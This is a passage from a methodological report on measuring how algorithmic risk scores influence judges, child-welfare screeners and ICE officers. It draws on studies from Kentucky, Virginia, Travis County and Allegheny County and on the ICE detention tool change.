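| Low to moderate (scores 5 and 6) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

If every judge heard the risk level after the law, and those who had not used it before would have reacted to it as the earlier users did, then judges had used it in 7.9 ÷ 9.9, or about 80%, of cases before the law. The difference at the higher threshold is then 6.2 = R + 0.2 × L, where R is the effect of the recommendation and L is the effect of the high-risk label. The jump there before the law was 6.5 = 0.8 × L + F, where F is the effect of a felony record. A high-risk label and a felony record should only make judges stricter, so L is between 0 and 8.1 points. R is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40%. Albright's March 2024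 draft put the effect at 50% for these cases.

The range does not account for uncertainty in the 80% figure, which is based on a 2.0-point difference that is not statistically significant. If judges had used the level in only half of cases before the law, L could be as high as 13 points, and the lower end of the range would fall to about zero.

The other check is less sensitive to this. Albright looked at people arrested for misdemeanors who had a score of 0, about 7% of cases. The calls about them are short, and a judge hardly needs a label to see that their risk is low. Their rate of lenient bail rose from a base of 66%, by 14 to 15 percentage points more than the rate for high-risk defendants, who got no new recommendation. The label can't have told judges much about the people with a score of 0, so the recommendation, or something else in the law that favoured them, must have changed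 judges' decisions.

None of this shows that the recommendation bound Kentucky's judges. Adding the jump to the base puts the rate of lenient bail at about 29% just below the threshold, so judges still overrode the recommendation in roughly 71% of cases there. The median Kentucky judge overrules it for about two-thirds of low- and moderate-risk defendants, according to the American Constitution Society (2018), and more than half of the law's initial effect had gone by early 2016, according to The Intercept (2020). Comparing decisions on either side of the threshold revealed an influence on about 6 decisions in 100, which could not have been seen from the 29% agreement rate alone.

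The group with a score of 0 also shows why an algorithm's influence can be welcome. Judges had been setting money bail or ordering detention for a third of these people, and the recommendation moved decisions towards what the facts supported. To find out whether the advice has become binding, an auditor has to check whether decisions also jump in cases whose facts plainly call for departing from it. The auditor has to split the cases near the threshold into clear and doubtful ones, using what was in the file at the time, and measure the jump in each group.

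### Blame or information

Albright thinks the recommendation worked by shielding judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge's mistake is public, but a needless detention stays hidden. A judge who released the defendant on the legislature's recommendation can pass some of the blame to the legislature.

In her model, the judge compares the expected loss from the two decisions. For harsh bail, this is the probability of detention times the weight the judge puts on detaining someone. For lenient bail, it is the probability of misconduct times the blame for it. Suppose harsh bail leads to detention half the time, and the judge gives detention a weight of 1 and blame for misconduct a weight of 4. The expected loss from harsh bail is then 0.5, and the judge prefers lenient bail as long as the risk of misconduct is below 12.5%. If following a lenient recommendation halves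 the blame, the limit rises to 25%. The judge now releases a defendant with a 20% risk, even though the judge's estimate of his risk hasn't changed.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a related pressure, in which people face an extra penalty for mistakes they make against the advice. They suggest that this penalty may come from audits and public criticism, or from people's tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains. Suppose a judge gives wrongly jailing someone a weight of 1 and wrongly releasing someone a weight of 4. Without advice, she should release a defendant if the risk is at most 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20%. If wrongly releasing someone against a recommendation to jail adds a penalty of 5, the limit falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 4 + 5) = 10%. She will then follow a recommendation to jail a defendant even if she has learned in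 the courtroom that his risk is only 15%. This comes close to what binding means, because she has information the tool lacks and fails to act on it. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the software should sometimes withhold its advice when it is unsure, so that people use their own knowledge freely.

The rival reading is that the recommendation simply informs judges. Albright's main argument against it is that officers calculated risk levels in the same way before and after the law, so the recommendation gave judges no new information about a defendant's risk. But "moderate" only ranks a defendant above "low" and doesn't show how likely he is to miss court, so a recommendation to release moderate-risk defendants could still lead a judge to think their risk is lower than she had assumed. This can't explain much of the rise for people with a score of 0, whose low risk was already obvious.

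Judges may also have been obeying the legislature. The Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011) provides that the court "shall order" the release of a low-risk defendant and "shall release" a moderate-risk one, which is stronger than ordinary advice. A judge who complies out of duty and one who welcomes protection from blame make the same decisions, so the jump can't distinguish between these motives. A default in an agency's software, with no statute behind it, might therefore have a much smaller effect.

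Evidence about the effect of blame has to come from situations in which blame changes while the advice stays the same. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, and they went back to normal soon afterwards. The algorithm was no better informed in election season, so fear of criticism is the natural explanation. That fear could also have made judges harsher towards high-risk defendants in general, whatever the tool recommended.

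### Jumps that are reasonable, and influence without a jump

A person who sees only a label may have good reason to treat people on either side of the threshold differently. Suppose 15% of moderate-risk defendants and 35% of high-risk defendants miss court or get arrested again, but the rates are 24% at a score of 13, just below the high-risk threshold, and 26% at 14, just above it. A judge who sees the exact scores should treat these two defendants almost alike, while a judge who hears only the labels learns that one belongs to a group whose risk is 20 percentage points higher.

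The auditor should therefore compare the observed jump with the one that this information would justify. Suppose judges in this court generally release 1 percentage point fewer defendants for each extra point of risk they are aware of. The labels would justify a jump of up to 20 points. An observed jump of 18 would be no evidence that judges are doing more than using the label sensibly. If the jump is 50, at least 30 points must come from something else, such as the recommendation, the blame or plain deference. The 20 points are an upper limit because judges also hear about the defendant's record, so they learn less from the label than a stranger would. In Kentucky, the jump before the law can serve as the benchmark, since it showed how judges reacted to the labels alone.

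How to interpret a jump depends on what the screen shows and preselects. Allegheny's high-risk protocol, for example, hides the score and preselects "screen in." A jump where the protocol begins, between scores of 17 and 18, would combine the effects of the default, the wording and the screener's inability to tell an 18 from a 20.

An algorithm's score can strongly influence decisions even when there is no jump at the threshold, so the absence of a jump doesn't show that people decide independently. For example, a hotline's software might give each call a score from 1 to 100 and recommend an investigation from 50 upwards. The screeners ignore the recommendation but treat the score as their own judgment, so they investigate 48% of calls with a score of 48, 50% of calls with a score of 50, 52% of calls with a score of 52, and so on. The plot of investigation rates against scores is a straight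 line with no jump at 50. Yet if the model had given a particular call 80 instead of 20, the chance of an investigation would have risen from 20% to 80%.

An auditor may also miss a real jump in a small office. With 400 cases on each side of the threshold and a decision rate of about 30%, chance can produce a gap of 6 percentage points in either direction, so an effect as large as Kentucky's could easily go unnoticed. The auditor should report the range of jumps the data can't rule out, instead of saying there was no jump.

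Even a well-measured jump describes only the cases near the threshold. Staff might weigh borderline cases carefully but stop reading the file when the score is 20 out of 20. In Kentucky, Albright used high-risk defendants as a comparison and found increases of 10 to 20 points at every score from 0 to 13, so the law's effect extended beyond the threshold.

### When the model or the threshold changes

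Agencies often update their tools, and an auditor who pools scores from different versions may be comparing very different people. Kentucky revised its assessment on March 18, 2011, less than three months before the new law. It dropped one question, changed the points for seven others and raised the high-risk threshold from 13 to 14 points. A defendant with a pending case, earlier misdemeanor convictions, a history of drug abuse, no verified address or means of support, and a friend willing to come to court with him went from 10 points and moderate risk to 14 points and high risk. Someone on probation for a violent felony, with a history of drug abuse, missed dates in both criminal and traffic court, and no verified means of support, went from 13 points and high risk to 9 points and moderate risk. Albright avoided this problem by dropping every case from before the revision, which is why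 her estimate for the period before the law is so noisy.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, compared two models with similar overall performance and found that they put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. An applicant just above a score threshold under one model may therefore be far from it under the other.

If only the threshold has moved, the auditor can plot decisions against the distance from the threshold in force on the day, and estimate the jump for each period before combining the estimates. The auditor can also test whether the change itself affected decisions. If an agency lowers the threshold from 18 to 16, calls scoring 16 or 17 get a recommendation they wouldn't have got before, and the auditor can check whether decisions on them changed more than decisions on other calls. This test fails if the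 agency moved the threshold for a reason that also affects decisions, such as hiring more investigators.

Jumps at a threshold are harder to study when the model keeps learning, because each case's score depends partly on what happened to earlier cases. Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025) propose a solution for hospitals in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models*. They calculate the score each patient would have received under every earlier model and threshold, and treat patients as comparable if their full sets of scores are similar. They use these sets to estimate how patients would fare with and without the treatment, then average the difference over patients whose current score is near the current threshold.

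They tested the method only in simulations. In one, a clinic could refer at most 30% of its patients to a prevention programme, and the software adjusted the threshold after every 100 patients to keep to that limit. The threshold rose from a risk of 10% to about 18%. The estimated effect of a referral was a 24.0-point rise in attendance, with a confidence interval from 19.3 to 28.8, and the true effect was 24.7 points.

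The method assumes that every patient above the threshold gets the treatment and nobody below it does. An auditor of an advisory tool can meet this condition by counting the recommendation as the treatment and the staff's decision as the outcome. But the method also assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, which may not hold because staff remember earlier advice. A few bad recommendations in March may make them sceptical in April. The auditor can look for such a change by estimating the jump separately for the weeks just after each update.

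Re-scoring is possible only if the agency has kept every version of the model, the dates on which each threshold applied, and the inputs as they stood at the time of each decision. If the database overwrites a defendant's record with later convictions, re-scoring will produce scores that no judge could have seen.

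## Comparing decisions with and without the tool

A jump at a threshold shows how the advice affects decisions only in cases near that threshold. To learn how far the tool changes decisions in general, an auditor has to compare decisions made with and without it. It is hard to find decisions that differ only in lacking the tool. Decisions from before the agency introduced it are the easiest to find but the least reliable for comparison. The comparison improves if the auditor also follows cases that never got the tool, and it is strongest if the agency withholds the tool from some cases at random.

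### Before and after

Suppose a hotline screened in 45% of reports in the year before it introduced a tool and 40% in the year after. The tool lowered the rate by 5 percentage points only if the rate would otherwise have stayed at 45%. But the agency may have retrained its staff in the same month, or the caseload may have changed. In 2014, for example, Pennsylvania widened its legal definition of child abuse and its list of people who must report it. Such changes can alter the mix of calls with or without a tool.

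Fixed capacity can hide a tool's effect. If a county has enough investigators for 400 families a month, its screeners will refer about 400 with or without a score, even if the tool changes which families they refer.

Comparing only cases close to the launch date removes much of the first problem, because laws and caseloads seldom change overnight. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2018) did this for Travis County, Texas, in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*. On January 14, 2013, the county went from giving almost no defendants a risk score to scoring about 80% of them. A pretrial officer calculated the score from six facts, such as age at arrest and past failures to appear, and often added a recommendation for the judge. The county had not advertised the exact date, so defendants were very unlikely to have timed their arrests around it.

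Sloan and colleagues compared defendants booked shortly before and shortly after the change. The share released on non-financial bond, which requires no payment, rose by 3 to 5 percentage points, and the share held for more than two days fell by about 3 points. In the version published in 2025, these changes are 6.5% and 8.5% of the earlier rates. To check whether chance could explain the rise in non-financial bond, they repeated the analysis for 910 earlier dates with no launch. About 98% of those dates produced a smaller estimate than the real launch date.

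The estimate averages over all defendants, including the roughly 20% without a score. If the policy worked only through the scores, a 4-point rise overall means an average rise of about 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 points among defendants who had one. But judges and pretrial staff also received training around the launch, and comparing decisions by date can't separate the effect of the training from that of the scores.

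The narrow window also limits what the auditor can conclude about later months. Sloan and colleagues found that the rise in non-financial bond had disappeared after two months, but they call this evidence only suggestive because other things could have changed in the meantime.

They report a similar pattern from Stevenson's study of Kentucky, which compared bail decisions before and after several changes to the state's risk assessment. By their account, she concluded that the scores changed how judges set bail and led to more missed court dates and pretrial crime, and she found some evidence that the effects faded. That fits the press report mentioned earlier that the effect of Kentucky's 2011 law faded.

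### Adding cases that never got the tool

An auditor can allow for other changes by following a group of cases to which the tool never applied. This design is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in cases with the tool) − (change in cases without it).

If the incarceration rate falls from 60% to 55% for defendants who get a score, and from 50% to 48% for those who don't, the tool's estimated effect is −5 − (−2) = −3 percentage points. This estimate is correct if both rates would have changed by the same amount without the tool.

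*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) uses this design to study felony sentencing in Virginia. In July 2002, the state introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who had no violent convictions and for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. If the score was below a cutoff, set to identify the 25% at lowest risk, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommended an alternative punishment, such as probation. Other defendants got no score and served as the comparison group. At the same time, the state made juvenile records easier for prosecutors and probation officers to obtain. That change applied to every kind of case, so subtracting the change in the comparison group's sentences should remove its effect.

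The score influenced sentences, even though the net effect on both incarceration and sentence length was close to zero. Defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges gave lower-scoring defendants shorter sentences and higher-scoring defendants longer ones, and the two changes cancelled out.

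An auditor who looks only at the overall detention rate can miss much of the tool's influence. If a tool changes 40 decisions in 1,000 from release to detention and another 40 from detention to release, the detention rate stays the same even though the tool changed 8% of decisions. Measuring the change in the detention rate separately for low and high scores will usually reveal these offsetting effects.

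Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation. Young defendants have higher risk scores, so full compliance would have raised their probability of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. The actual rise was 4 points. Their relative sentence length would have risen by 53% under full compliance, but rose by 12%. Both actual increases were about a quarter of the simulated ones. This comparison helps an auditor interpret the 4-point rise, which could be a large or a small response depending on how much following the recommendations would have changed decisions.

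The gap is good evidence that the score did not bind judges when they sentenced young people. Virginia's judges had long treated youth as a reason for leniency, but the score was built to predict reconviction and could not take this into account. However, judges were more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores, and racial disparities grew in the courts where the score had the most influence.

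A comparison group is less useful if the tool affects it too. In Virginia, the same judges sentenced defendants with and without scores, and may have applied what they learned from one group to the other. The state also wanted to divert low-risk defendants to free prison beds for violent offenders. If judges used those beds for longer sentences in the comparison group, the difference between the groups would no longer measure the tool's effect.

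Sometimes the rules leave no suitable comparison group for the decision itself. Allegheny County had to investigate all abuse reports both before and after it introduced the tool, so those reports could not serve as a comparison group for screening decisions. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) instead compares hotline referrals from 2010 to 2019 involving Black children with those involving only White children. The tool applied to both groups, so the comparison shows how it changed the gap between them, but not how it changed the screening rate of either.

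Before the tool was launched, staff screened in referrals involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often. After the launch, the gap narrowed by 3.3 points. It narrowed most, by 6.0 points, among referrals with scores of 18 to 20, most of which fell under the high-risk protocol that preselects "screen in." Among the 29 screeners who had handled at least 20 calls both before and after the launch, the variance of the racial gap across screeners fell to just over a fifth of its earlier level.

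Abuse reports could serve as a comparison group for a later outcome, the removal of a child from home. Investigators never see the score, so the tool can affect removals only by changing which families they visit. Relative to abuse reports, the racial gap in removals within three months narrowed by 1.7 points, or about half. This estimate is less certain than the screening result because it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The state had also erased abuse reports from before 2015, which left little data from before the launch to check that the groups were following parallel trends. Two of the three researchers built the tool for the county.

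### Showing the score at random

If a lottery decides which cases come with a score, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody recorded. Other reforms and changes in the caseload affect both groups equally.

The software should still calculate and store the score and recommendation in cases where it doesn't display them. The auditor can then see how often people reach the tool's answer unaided. Let A₀ be the agreement rate when the advice is hidden and A₁ the rate when it is shown. If people who would have agreed anyway still agree after seeing the advice, the share of the remaining cases in which they switch to it is

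γ = (A₁ − A₀) ÷ (1 − A₀).

This is the reliance probability from the first section, measured without asking anyone for a first opinion. A lottery would therefore let us distinguish the two agencies in that section, which had the same agreement rate.

Imai and colleagues ran such a trial, the PSA trial mentioned earlier, in Dane County, Wisconsin. They randomised, case by case, whether the judge received the PSA at a defendant's first court appearance. The judge had the other case information either way and made every decision.

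The researchers also wanted to know whether the PSA made decisions more accurate. Missing outcomes make this hard, but randomisation offers a way around that. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases. A decision is a mistake if the judge imposes cash bail on someone who would have behaved well without it, or releases without cash bail someone who then misses court or is arrested again.

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
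|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 700 | 720 |
| Of these, later missed court or were arrested | 140 | 130 |
| Of these, behaved well | 560 | 590 |

With the PSA, the judge released 10 fewer people per 1,000 cases who went on to cause trouble. Nobody knows how many of the defendants given cash bail would have behaved well without it, but the lottery makes the total number who would behave well if released about the same in both groups. So if the judge released 30 more of them with the PSA, he imposed needless cash bail on about 30 fewer. Adding the two differences gives about 40 fewer mistakes per 1,000 cases, though the total number of mistakes remains unknown. The calculation assumes that the PSA affects defendants' behaviour only through the bail decision.

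In the trial, accuracy did not change significantly, and the algorithm's recommendations alone were worse than the judge's decisions. Always following the tool would therefore have made the decisions worse.

Showing workers a score can also improve outcomes. Grimon and Mills randomised whether child-protection workers could see a risk score, and Rittenhouse and colleagues report that fewer children went to hospital with injuries when workers could see it. The results suggest that the score let workers concentrate on other important parts of the allegations. If so, the tool influenced their decisions without replacing their judgment.

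A lottery can still misestimate the tool's influence. A judge who has seen scores in earlier cases may remember what kinds of defendants tend to score high, even when the score is hidden. This makes the two groups more alike and the tool's influence look smaller than it is. Randomising by judge instead of by case avoids this, but few courts have enough judges. Shared capacity can make the influence look larger than it is. If screeners who see scores fill most of the available investigation slots, colleagues who don't see them have to close reports they would otherwise have sent on.

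### A technical fault in a western county

Sometimes an accident determines, almost at random, which cases are decided with the tool. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where teams of up to three caseworkers and a supervisor discuss up to four child-welfare reports in an hour. The county introduced a risk score from 1 to 20 in December 2021. Because of a technical limitation in its case management system, teams could see the score in morning sessions but not in the afternoon.

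The score came with a risk category and a colour but no recommendation, and the county told supervisors to treat it as one more piece of information. The model uses the family's history but not the current allegation, so a team could have good reason to screen in a report with a low score.

Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the score had modest effects, mainly fewer investigations of low-risk reports and more informal assessments in place of formal investigations. Their estimates imply that teams screened in low-risk reports about 9 percentage points less often when they consulted the score. But supervisors chose whether to consult it, and may have done so for different kinds of reports. Comparing sessions by whether the score was available avoids that problem but gives a much less certain result. For the lowest-risk reports, the estimated drop was 3.7 points with a standard error of 2.3,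 so the true effect could easily be zero.

The display was not the only difference between morning and afternoon sessions. Morning teams screened in 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, the opposite of what one would expect if the score reduced investigations. The average risk score was the same, but the mix of reporters and allegations differed, and reports that a morning team had no time for could go to an afternoon team. The paper describes a design that would correct for such differences by subtracting the morning–afternoon gap from before the launch. However, it reports that unreliable timestamps prevented the researchers from telling morning sessions from afternoon ones throughout the study period, which made a standard difference-in-differences estimate impossible. The county's experience is therefore weaker evidence than a lottery, though an auditor with better timestamps could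 make good use of a similar display fault.

### People whose response changes

All these estimates are harder to interpret if a judge's response to the tool changes over time, as the interviews with judges in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* suggest it does. Judges used scores to justify punitive decisions that also eased competing pressures to get through heavy caseloads with few resources, protect the public while imposing the least restrictive conditions, and follow the law under public scrutiny. These pressures vary, so the same judge may rely on a score one month and disregard it the next.

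The size of an estimate can depend on when the study took place. Suppose a score changes 2% of a court's decisions on quiet days and 12% on busy ones. A trial in which 20% of the days are busy will find an influence of 4%, and one in which 70% are busy will find 9%. Both estimates are correct for their own period. An auditor who ran the first trial and then measured 9% a year later might conclude that judges had become more deferential, when only the court's workload had changed. Recording the caseload and reporting the effect separately for busy and quiet days helps prevent this mistake.

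Judges' responses to the tool change over time, so labeling individual judges as deferential is also risky. Some who look highly responsive in one period will have been under unusual pressure and will look ordinary in the next. The auditor should identify deferential judges in one set of months and check the label in another.

Judges who cite a score only to justify a decision they have already made would decide the same way with the score hidden, so a randomised trial would correctly show that the score had no influence on their decisions.

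### Influence that is no cause for concern

Comparing decisions made with and without a tool measures the tool's influence. A good tool that people use well also changes decisions, so the size of that influence doesn't show whether staff weighed the cases.

Better outcomes don't show whether the tool has become binding, either. In Allegheny, Rittenhouse and colleagues counted how often staff closed a report and a child from the same referral entered foster care within six months. These cases fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of referrals involving only White children and from 3.0% to 2.7% of those involving Black children, and the improvement came from the high-risk group. But in that group, staff also investigated more families from which no child was removed within six months. Both changes would occur if screeners weighed each high-risk case more carefully, but also if they simply accepted the preselected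 "screen in" and the tool was good at finding children in danger.

As with jumps at a threshold, it helps to measure the influence separately in clear and doubtful cases. An advisory tool should produce a pattern such as an influence of 20 points in doubtful cases and none in clear ones. If the influence is 20 points in both, staff are probably following the score without weighing the file.

### Influence over time

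The studies above differ not only in how much the tool changed decisions, but in how long the change lasted.

| Place | What staff received | Early effect | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travis County | Score, often with an officer's recommendation | More release on non-financial bond | Gone after two months |
| Virginia | Recommendation of an alternative punishment for low scores | Shorter sentences for low scores, longer for high ones | Judges appeared to use scores less |
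| Western county | Score and colour, no recommendation | Fewer low-risk reports screened in | Faded |
| Allegheny, all scores | Score, with a default for some referrals | Narrower racial gap in screening | Gap widened again |
| Allegheny, scores 18 to 20 | Mostly "screen in" by default, with supervisor approval needed to depart | Narrower racial gap in screening | Lasted |

The effect lasted only where most cases came with a default and departing from it took extra work. This suggests that defaults keep their influence longer than scores do. However, the places differ in many other ways, and the Allegheny figures measure a racial gap rather than the overall screening rate.

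When a tool's influence fades, that is usually evidence that it has not become binding, since people who had stopped using their own judgment would probably keep following it. Sloan and colleagues think judges in Travis County may have paid close attention to the scores just after their training and lost interest once the novelty wore off. Stevenson and Doleac take the decline in Virginia as a sign that judges did not find the score useful.

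In the western county, however, teams consulted the score more often as its effect faded. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff had either stopped acting on it or internalised its predictions. Staff who have internalised a score apply it even when they can't see it, so their decisions without the score come to resemble their decisions with it, even though the tool still strongly influences both. The researchers doubt that staff saw enough scores during the study to internalise them. Another possible explanation is that the predictions became less accurate.

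If an agency has reliable records from before the launch, an auditor can distinguish the first two explanations by checking which group of decisions changed. If staff have stopped acting on the score, decisions made with it will drift back to the pre-launch pattern. If they have internalised it, decisions made without it will drift towards what the tool would have recommended.

The same check helps when the score's influence grows. If decisions made with the score have moved closer to its advice, staff may have learned that it is reliable, or they may have stopped questioning it. If decisions made without the score have become less accurate, staff may be losing the ability to decide well on their own. This decline in accuracy should worry an agency even if the score is excellent, because staff will be less able to notice when the score is wrong.

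Stable influence is harder to interpret. It may come from a tool that keeps giving staff useful information, or from a rule that makes it burdensome to disagree. Agencies have a reason to prefer such rules, since a tool that staff ignore is a waste of money. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could counter fading influence by presuming that every high-risk report will be screened in unless the team gives reasons not to. That could preserve the influence of a good score, but it would also make it harder for staff to depart from a bad one.

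## What happens when the advice is wrong or is changed

The size of a tool's influence doesn't show whether staff weigh each case, so an auditor also needs to see what they do when the advice is wrong. This provides the most direct evidence, because careful staff will often depart from wrong advice while deferential staff will follow it.

An auditor can also look for deference when an agency suddenly changes the advice while the cases stay the same. Suppose a tool recommends release for 200 of every 1,000 defendants and detention for the rest, and judges follow every recommendation. The agency then reprograms the tool to recommend detention for everyone. Judges who had been deciding on the facts will still release about 200 people, so their agreement rate will drop from 100% to 80%. Judges who had been deferring will detain all 1,000 and their agreement rate will stay at 100%, so a steady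 rate after such a change is a warning sign that the advice has become binding.

### The Allegheny glitch

For its first two and a half years, the Allegheny tool often showed screeners the wrong score. Some of its database queries wrongly returned zero, so the model could score a family with several earlier referrals as if it had none. Screeners did not know about the fault, which lasted until February 2019, according to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022).

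Correct records made it possible to recalculate the scores later. De-Arteaga and colleagues could then compare the score each screener had seen with the corrected score, and check which one the decisions followed. They excluded referrals without a score, those that staff must investigate by law, and those about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 referrals.

The researchers first checked whether the tool influenced staff, since people who ignore a score will also ignore its errors. Staff screened in about 45% of referrals both before and after the launch, probably because the county investigates as many families as its resources allow. But they chose different families after the launch, screening in 71% of referrals whose corrected score called for the "mandatory screen-in" label, up from 58%.

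The wrong scores then showed how closely staff followed what was on the screen.

| What the screener saw | Corrected score | Screen-in rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label | Any | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label | Too low for the label | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Higher than the one shown | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Same as the one shown, or lower | About 30% |

Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated about twice as often when the tool had understated the family's risk. If they had simply followed the displayed score, they would have investigated these referrals equally often whatever the corrected score was. They must have picked up the risk from the call or from the family's records.

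When screeners sent an investigator to a family whose score of 11 to 15 was too low, the county accepted the family for services in more than half of cases, compared with 15% for other families in that range. This suggests that the screeners were right to investigate. Investigators never see the score, so their findings are a useful check on the screeners' decisions.

### Scores that were too high

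The evidence that staff resisted scores that were too high is much weaker. A later version of the study covered 10,946 referrals after the launch. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that 1,958 of these should have carried the mandatory label but did not, and only 41 carried it by mistake. Staff screened in the referrals that should have carried the label at about the same rate whether or not they saw the label.

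The 41 referrals are weak evidence of automation bias. Staff screened them in more often than similar referrals without the label, and the resulting investigations led to services less often. The difference in screen-in rates did not meet the strict significance threshold the researchers had set. With only 41 cases, the margin of error for a screen-in rate is about plus or minus 15 percentage points. The 57% in the table comes from an overlapping set of referrals and probably depends on about as few cases, so the difference between it and 66% could easily be due to chance. Staff may well have followed the mandatory label when it was wrong, since closing the report required a supervisor's approval.

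People can accept mistaken advice when it errs in one direction but resist it when it errs in the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise a study of sentencing in Maryland, where officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges became more lenient when the recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly low, but tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high. An audit of only the low errors would have overstated how much the judges deferred to recommendations, and an audit of only the high errors would have understated it.

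### Why the glitch is weaker than an experiment

Unlike an experiment, the glitch did not assign wrong scores at random. Replacing a figure with zero changes nothing if the true figure is already zero, so the errors probably affected families with longer histories more. De-Arteaga and colleagues confirmed that the case data partly predicted the size of the error.

Oddly, among referrals with the same corrected score, staff were more likely to screen in a family when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct. A low score is very unlikely to make a screener more willing to investigate, so these families must have been riskier in ways that even the corrected score missed.

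The families' extra risk could also hide some deference. Suppose a falsely low score reduces the screen-in rate by 10 percentage points, but the families who get such scores are risky enough to raise it by 10. The rate will then be the same as for correct scores, as if staff had ignored the display. The researchers therefore use the data mainly to show that staff did not follow the score indiscriminately, and are cautious about calling it automation bias where staff appear to have followed the score.

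"Wrong" here means only that the score differed from what the model would have produced with the right inputs, so the glitch can't show how staff respond when the model works as designed but misjudges a family.

### Screeners who had never worked without the tool

De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that other offices may not do as well. Allegheny's screeners still heard the call and could look up the correct figures in the family's records. Many had learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret those records. The researchers wondered whether people hired later would catch as many errors.

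The tool also did not explain its score. If it had displayed the figures behind the score, staff might have noticed the false zeros. But they might equally have trusted the display, stopped checking the original records, and so missed more families at risk.

Cheng and Chouldechova tested whether experience mattered. They classed 11 screeners as senior, who had handled at least 300 referrals before the launch and 300 after it, and 16 as junior, who started after the launch and had handled at least 300. Another 49 were mostly temporary staff. For referrals with the same characteristics, each extra point on the score raised the chance of an investigation by about 0.8 percentage points for senior screeners and 1.1 for junior ones. Between a score of 1 and a score of 20, the chance rose by about 15 points for senior screeners and 21 for junior ones.

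Newer staff followed the score slightly more closely than senior staff but corrected its errors just as well. Outside the mandatory band, screeners were more likely to screen in a referral when its score was too low than when the same score was correct, by 14 points for senior and temporary screeners and 15 points for junior ones. None of the three groups adjusted noticeably when the score was too high.

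The junior screeners' results make it less likely that staff caught errors only because they had once worked without the tool. Access to the call and the records is a more plausible reason, though the researchers couldn't test it because every screener had that access. Junior screeners worked in the same office as experienced colleagues, so their results don't show what happens once everyone who had worked without the tool has left. Supervisors said they sometimes gave complex cases to senior staff, which could also affect the comparison.

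Staff corrected many decisions without learning that the software was faulty. An agency therefore can't rely on responsive staff to discover a fault, because each of them sees only an occasional surprising score and may have no reason to report it.

Any agency that discovers a similar fault can repeat the study if it has kept the scores staff saw. The auditor recalculates the scores, then takes cases where staff saw the same recommendation and compares decisions made when it was correct with those made when it was wrong. The auditor does this separately for errors in each direction. If the fault affected unusual cases more often, the auditor should also compare cases with similar facts.

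### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has a risk-assessment tool that advises its officers whether to detain or release the people it arrests. Like judges setting bail, the officers consider whether a person is dangerous or likely to abscond. Before June 5, 2017, the tool recommended detention or release, or referred the case to a supervisor. On that day, ICE removed the release recommendation and cut the number of referrals by two-thirds. From then on, the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

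Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions made shortly before and after ICE changed its risk assessment tool. The share of people released, outright or on bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. The people ICE arrested are unlikely to have become much more dangerous overnight, so the change to the tool is the likely cause, and about half of the earlier releases had probably depended on the old version.

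Officers became only slightly more likely to override a detention recommendation. To keep releasing the same kinds of people as before, they would have had to override the new recommendations much more often. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who decided on release, which cancelled out some of the extra overrides.

Before the change, according to Hausman, ICE officers had overridden well over half of the software's release recommendations and virtually none of its detention recommendations. Officers who simply trusted the software would have followed both, which counts against deference as an explanation. They seem to have treated a detention recommendation as close to final and a release recommendation as a suggestion. By comparison, Virginia's judges overrode 57% of recommendations to divert an offender from prison or jail and 27% of recommendations against it.

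Hierarchy is another explanation. Unlike judges, who are independent, ICE officers answer to supervisors, so an officer who releases someone against the advice has to expect to be overruled. A release recommendation may also have shielded officers from blame, as Albright thinks Kentucky's did for judges. When ICE removed that recommendation, officers might have chosen detention even if their view of the case hadn't changed.

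Officers may also have understood the change as an order. ICE changed the software to detain more people. If so, officers' compliance had little to do with the tool's accuracy, and the software worked like a memo from management but was much less visible. Hausman argues that agencies should make such policy changes openly, as they should when no algorithm is involved.

The increase in supervisors' reversals fits hierarchy and policy better than simple trust in the tool, though trust may also have played a part. Hausman also couldn't separate the effect of the recommendations from that of the flight-risk scores, which changed as well. An auditor inside the agency could collect the instructions staff received at the time and check whether officers with lenient supervisors reacted less to the change. If officers followed the tool out of trust, their supervisor's leniency should make little difference.

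The effect on an arrested person is the same under all three explanations. The rules still allowed release, and officers had recently been releasing people in similar circumstances, but the chance of release had halved. This is strong evidence that the advice had become binding in many of those cases. Which explanation is correct matters when the agency tries to fix the problem, because training officers to question the software won't help if they follow it out of worry about their supervisors.

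### Recording a judgment before the advice appears

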